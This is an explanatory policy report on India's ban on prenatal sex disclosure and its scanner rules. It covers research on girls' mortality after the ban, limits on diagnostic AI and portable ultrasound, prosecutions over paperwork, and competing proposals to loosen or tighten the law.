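A hospital could audit a fetal ultrasound model without telling anyone the sex before birth, by waiting for the births and then comparing how often the model had missed heart defects in boys and in girls. The comparison would leave out pregnancies that ended early, which probably include many of the most severe defects.

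Doctors sometimes need to know a fetus's sex to make a diagnosis that cannot wait. Besides the sex-linked disorders that Indian law allows doctors to test for, some malformations occur in only one sex. For example, posterior urethral valves block the flow of urine in boys and can enlarge the fetal bladder. A doctor who sees an enlarged bladder needs to know the sex to judge how likely this cause is. If a model could not identify the sex, a radiologist could still check. But under the Indian hospitals' plan to let technicians replace radiologists, the loss would be greater because neither the technician nor the model would know the sex.

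### Girls born after India's ban

A ban on disclosure leaves the diagnostic tool intact, so its harm comes mainly from withholding the information. If parents who want a son cannot learn the sex of a fetus, some will have daughters they did not want, and some will keep having children until they have a boy. Dasgupta and Sharma studied what happened to these children in India.

They used four national health surveys, in which mothers listed every child they had given birth to and every child who had died. The bans began at different times in different states, so children born in the same year could be covered in one state and not in another. The main equation was

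Y = β₀ + β₁Ban + β₂Girl + β₃(Ban × Girl) + controls + ε

Y is 1 if the child died before a given age and 0 if not. Ban is 1 for children born after their state's ban began, and Girl is 1 for girls. The equation controls for the mother, the year of birth, the birth order and each state's trend. Because it has a separate term for each mother, β₃ measures how the ban changed a girl's risk of dying compared with her brothers'.

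Girls are naturally hardier than boys in early childhood. The ban was followed by a large reduction in that advantage:

| Age at death | Average deaths per 1,000 children | Girls' advantage without the ban | Girls' advantage with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 44 | 16.2 | 8.4 |
| Under 1 year | 63 | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| Under 5 years | 72 | 10.0 | 2.2 |

The advantage is how many fewer girls than boys died per 1,000. For deaths in the first year, it shrank by 9 per 1,000, about 14% of the average death rate.

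The girls who survived also grew less well. Among second and later children, girls' height and weight for their age fell by 0.17 and 0.16 standard deviations relative to their brothers'. Mothers breastfed girls for less time relative to boys, by about 1% of the average.

Dasgupta and Sharma found that mothers of girls received about 2% fewer tetanus shots than mothers of boys. Mothers normally get these shots during pregnancy, when a working ban should have kept parents from knowing the sex. Either some parents still found out, or something other than discrimination explains this small difference.

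### Larger families

Dasgupta and Sharma also compared families whose first child was a girl with those whose first child was a boy. As in Rastogi and Sharma's study, the ban should have affected families with a first-born girl more. Compared with mothers of first-born boys, mothers of first-born girls became more likely to have another child after the ban. Deaths among their later children also rose relative to the other group, by about 15% in the first month, 14% in the first year and 11% before the age of five.

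Larger families can harm boys too, since more siblings share the same food, money and attention. In the journal version, *How does a ban on sex-selective abortions affect child health?* (2024), Dasgupta and Sharma report higher death rates for both girls and boys in families with a first-born girl. They now put more weight on family size, though in a summary of the revised work they say they cannot rule out discrimination against girls as well.

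The revised estimates are much larger. The rise in deaths in families with a first-born girl is now about 26% at all three ages. Both versions use the same surveys and cover almost the same years, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how the researchers set up the comparison, which makes it less reliable than the direction.

Schooling may also have suffered. Rastogi and Sharma found that parents invested less in girls' education relative to boys' after the ban. In *Banning sex-selective abortion has unintended effects on the health and education*, Sharma (2023) describes worse educational results in the families the ban affected most.

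### How strong is the evidence of harm?

In *The Unintended Effects of a Ban on Sex-Selective Abortion on Infant Mortality*, Nandi found that the law generally did not change girls' infant mortality relative to boys'. Some of his additional analyses showed a small increase, which Dasgupta and Sharma report as 0.06% in the analysis that compared children of the same mother.

Nandi's main analysis compared states, while Dasgupta and Sharma's compared siblings, which controls for lasting differences between families. That probably explains only part of the disagreement, because Dasgupta and Sharma still found an increase, though a weakly significant one, when they ran a simpler comparison like Nandi's on their own data.

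Their method also has a weakness. It uses the same birth-year controls for girls and boys, and the ban began in 1996 in nearly all of India. If something else worsened girls' survival relative to boys' from the late 1990s, the estimated effect of the ban would include much of that change. The result hardly changes when they leave out Maharashtra and Jammu and Kashmir, which suggests that it rests mainly on comparing India before and after 1996. In their favour, they found no significant change in the gap between girls and boys during the ten years before the ban.

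Research on the spread of ultrasound supports them. Anukriti, Bhalotra and Tam (2021), in *On the Quantity and Quality of Girls*, found that as access to sex detection grew, girls' survival improved relative to boys'. For every three girls aborted, one more girl survived to age five. If the same ratio held in reverse, a ban that led to three more births of girls would also lead to one more girl dying before age five.

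Dasgupta and Sharma's first set of figures gives a similar ratio. They found that the ban raised the share of girls among births by about 2%, or roughly 20 girls for every 1,000. The extra deaths before the age of five came to about 8 per 1,000 girls, which would cancel two-fifths of the gain.

A supporter of the ban can argue that, on these figures, it still leaves more girls alive, and that the answer to neglect is to protect daughters. But some of the children who die or grow up undernourished would have been born even without the ban, so it harms them while protecting others.

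A campaign to change attitudes might reduce that harm. Dasgupta and Sharma also studied the first 100 districts of Beti Bachao Beti Padhao, the 2015 programme of publicity and stricter enforcement. In families with a first-born girl, fewer babies died in their first month, and young children's height and weight improved. The programme did not change the share of girls among births. These results are early because the data ended within 18 months of the launch, and many of the children had lived under the programme for only part of their lives.

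### Scans that patients do not get

India's controls on ultrasound scanners affect every patient who needs a scan, although most scans have nothing to do with pregnancy. Limits on who may operate a machine and where it may be located matter most in villages, which have few radiologists and where portable scanners would be especially useful. *PCPNDT Act Reform* (2026), by the exam-coaching company Vajiram and Ravi, begins with a 45-year-old woman in rural Assam who found a lump in her breast but refused to travel two hours.

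Vajiram and Ravi describe a pilot study in which people with minimal training scanned breasts with portable machines and AI analysed the images. The system flagged every confirmed cancer, which is promising, but a system that flags far too many women could do the same, so the false alarm rate matters as much. If the method works, village health workers could do the scanning. Some AI systems can also write a report without storing or displaying the full image, which would make them hard to misuse for finding out a fetus's sex.

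It is hard to say how many diagnoses India's rules prevent. A village without a scanner might not have one under looser rules either, because machines and training cost money. The harm to patients from the reported refusal to allow diagnostic AI for ultrasound is also uncertain. It depends on how many defects such software would find that Indian radiologists miss, and on how many patients see no radiologist at all.

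The risk of prosecution may also discourage doctors from offering pregnancy scans. The doctor in *Dr. Ramesh v. State of Maharashtra Anr* (2026), the Supreme Court case about blanks in Form F, had argued earlier that the hospital's staff were responsible for the records, but a lower court rejected this in 2017. A doctor can therefore face a criminal case over a form that someone else filled in.

Clinics can also lose their registration long before a court reviews the decision. Justice Tiwari (2026), in *Dr. Kriti Singh Bisht & Another vs District Magistrate & Others*, recounts how officials in Uttarakhand inspected an ultrasound clinic, found irregularities and cancelled its registration in February 2019. The owners challenged the decision that year, and the case was still before the High Court in November 2026. Even without the cancellation, the registration would have expired almost five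 years before that. The irregularities may have been serious, but if they were not, patients lost a local clinic without good reason.

India has recently become more lenient about paperwork in other health laws. In *Simplifying Laws, Strengthening Trust* (2026), the government's Press Information Bureau objects that a wrongly filled form or a missed deadline could sometimes lead to prison. A law passed that spring changed 35 provisions in five health laws, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Decriminalises Minor Clinic Violations Under Jan Vishwas Reforms* (2026). The laws listed in IANS's *Jan Vishwas Bill, 2026 decriminalises minor offences in health sector* (2026) include those on pharmacies, food safety and clinics, but not the PCPNDT Act.

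### Proposals to loosen or tighten the Act

In June 2026, there were calls to amend the Act in opposite directions. Vajiram and Ravi's article supports allowing uses of ultrasound with built-in safeguards, such as AI-assisted breast scans. Two days earlier, the Maharashtra legislator Rahul Kul demanded stricter amendments after police exposed an illegal sex-testing operation in Pune district (ANI, *Daund MLA Rahul Kul Demands Stricter PCPNDT Act Amendments*, 2026). He said an unqualified person had used portable machines with a doctor's help. A state minister promised tough action and the necessary amendments.

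Both sides are talking about portable scanners used by people who are not radiologists, such as a village health worker looking for breast cancer or an agent selling fetal sex tests. Exempting machines that accept only high-frequency probes, which cannot show the sex of a fetus, would help the health worker but not the agent. It would not help pregnant women in the same villages, who need a machine that can image the fetus.

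The president of the Indian Medical Association, R.V. Asokan, wants to go much further and legalize prenatal sex tests. In April 2024 he argued that a ban may stop families from aborting girls but that some will then kill them after birth, and he suggested identifying the sex and then protecting the girls, according to Udayavani's *Why not detect sex of foetus, then protect girl child* (2024). When he called for legalization later that year, he asked what the law had produced in 30 years, according to OdishaBytes' *Medical Body Chief Calls For Legalising Prenatal Gender Determination In India*. Under his proposal, officials would "tag" and monitor each fetus after the test and hold people responsible for any harm to it, according to Eka Care's *IMA President Calls for Legalization of Prenatal Gender Detection Tests*.

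The association has not always taken this position. In a 2006 resolution, which the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare reprinted, it condemned prenatal sex determination and advised members not to take part. But Scroll.in reported that the association supported the minister Maneka Gandhi when she suggested making the test mandatory and tracking pregnancies with female fetuses. She then said she had only been discussing how to enforce the existing law. A BMJ blog post describes widespread disbelief that a minister had made the proposal.

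Dasgupta and Sharma's results give some support to Asokan's warning about girls after birth, although they point more to neglect and crowded families than to killing. Asokan's claim that the law has achieved little is harder to defend. Eka Care's article cites a rise from 927 women per 1,000 men in 1991 to 943 in 2011, but those figures cover people of all ages, most of whom were born before the law took effect. The ratio among children under seven fell over the same period, and Nandi and Deolalikar's estimate implies that it would have fallen further without the law.

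Defenders of the Act expect legalizing prenatal sex tests to lead to more abortions of girls. The New Indian's *Perils of legalising prenatal gender detection in India* (2024) makes this argument, citing the continuing preference for sons. An article in The Wire supports doctors' demands for protection from violence but calls their campaign to weaken the Act disappointing. In its June 2026 ruling, the Supreme Court said that strict enforcement must continue until attitudes change, according to The Pioneer's *Strict enforcement of PCPNDT Act needed* (2026).

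Monitoring would also harm patients in ways that the current law does not. India has more than 20 million births a year, so officials would have to follow about ten million pregnancies with girls. They could not easily tell an abortion from a miscarriage, so a woman who lost a wanted pregnancy could become a suspect. Some women would probably avoid registering their pregnancies and miss medical care. If the monitoring failed, families would know the sex and nothing would stop them from aborting girls.

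A more modest reform would change the paperwork rules but keep the ban on disclosure. Officials could fine a clinic for an occasional blank on Form F and reserve prosecution for missing or false forms. Prosecutors would lose some easy cases, and a dishonest clinic might leave blanks on purpose. But an honest radiologist could offer scans to pregnant women without risking prison over a colleague's mistake.
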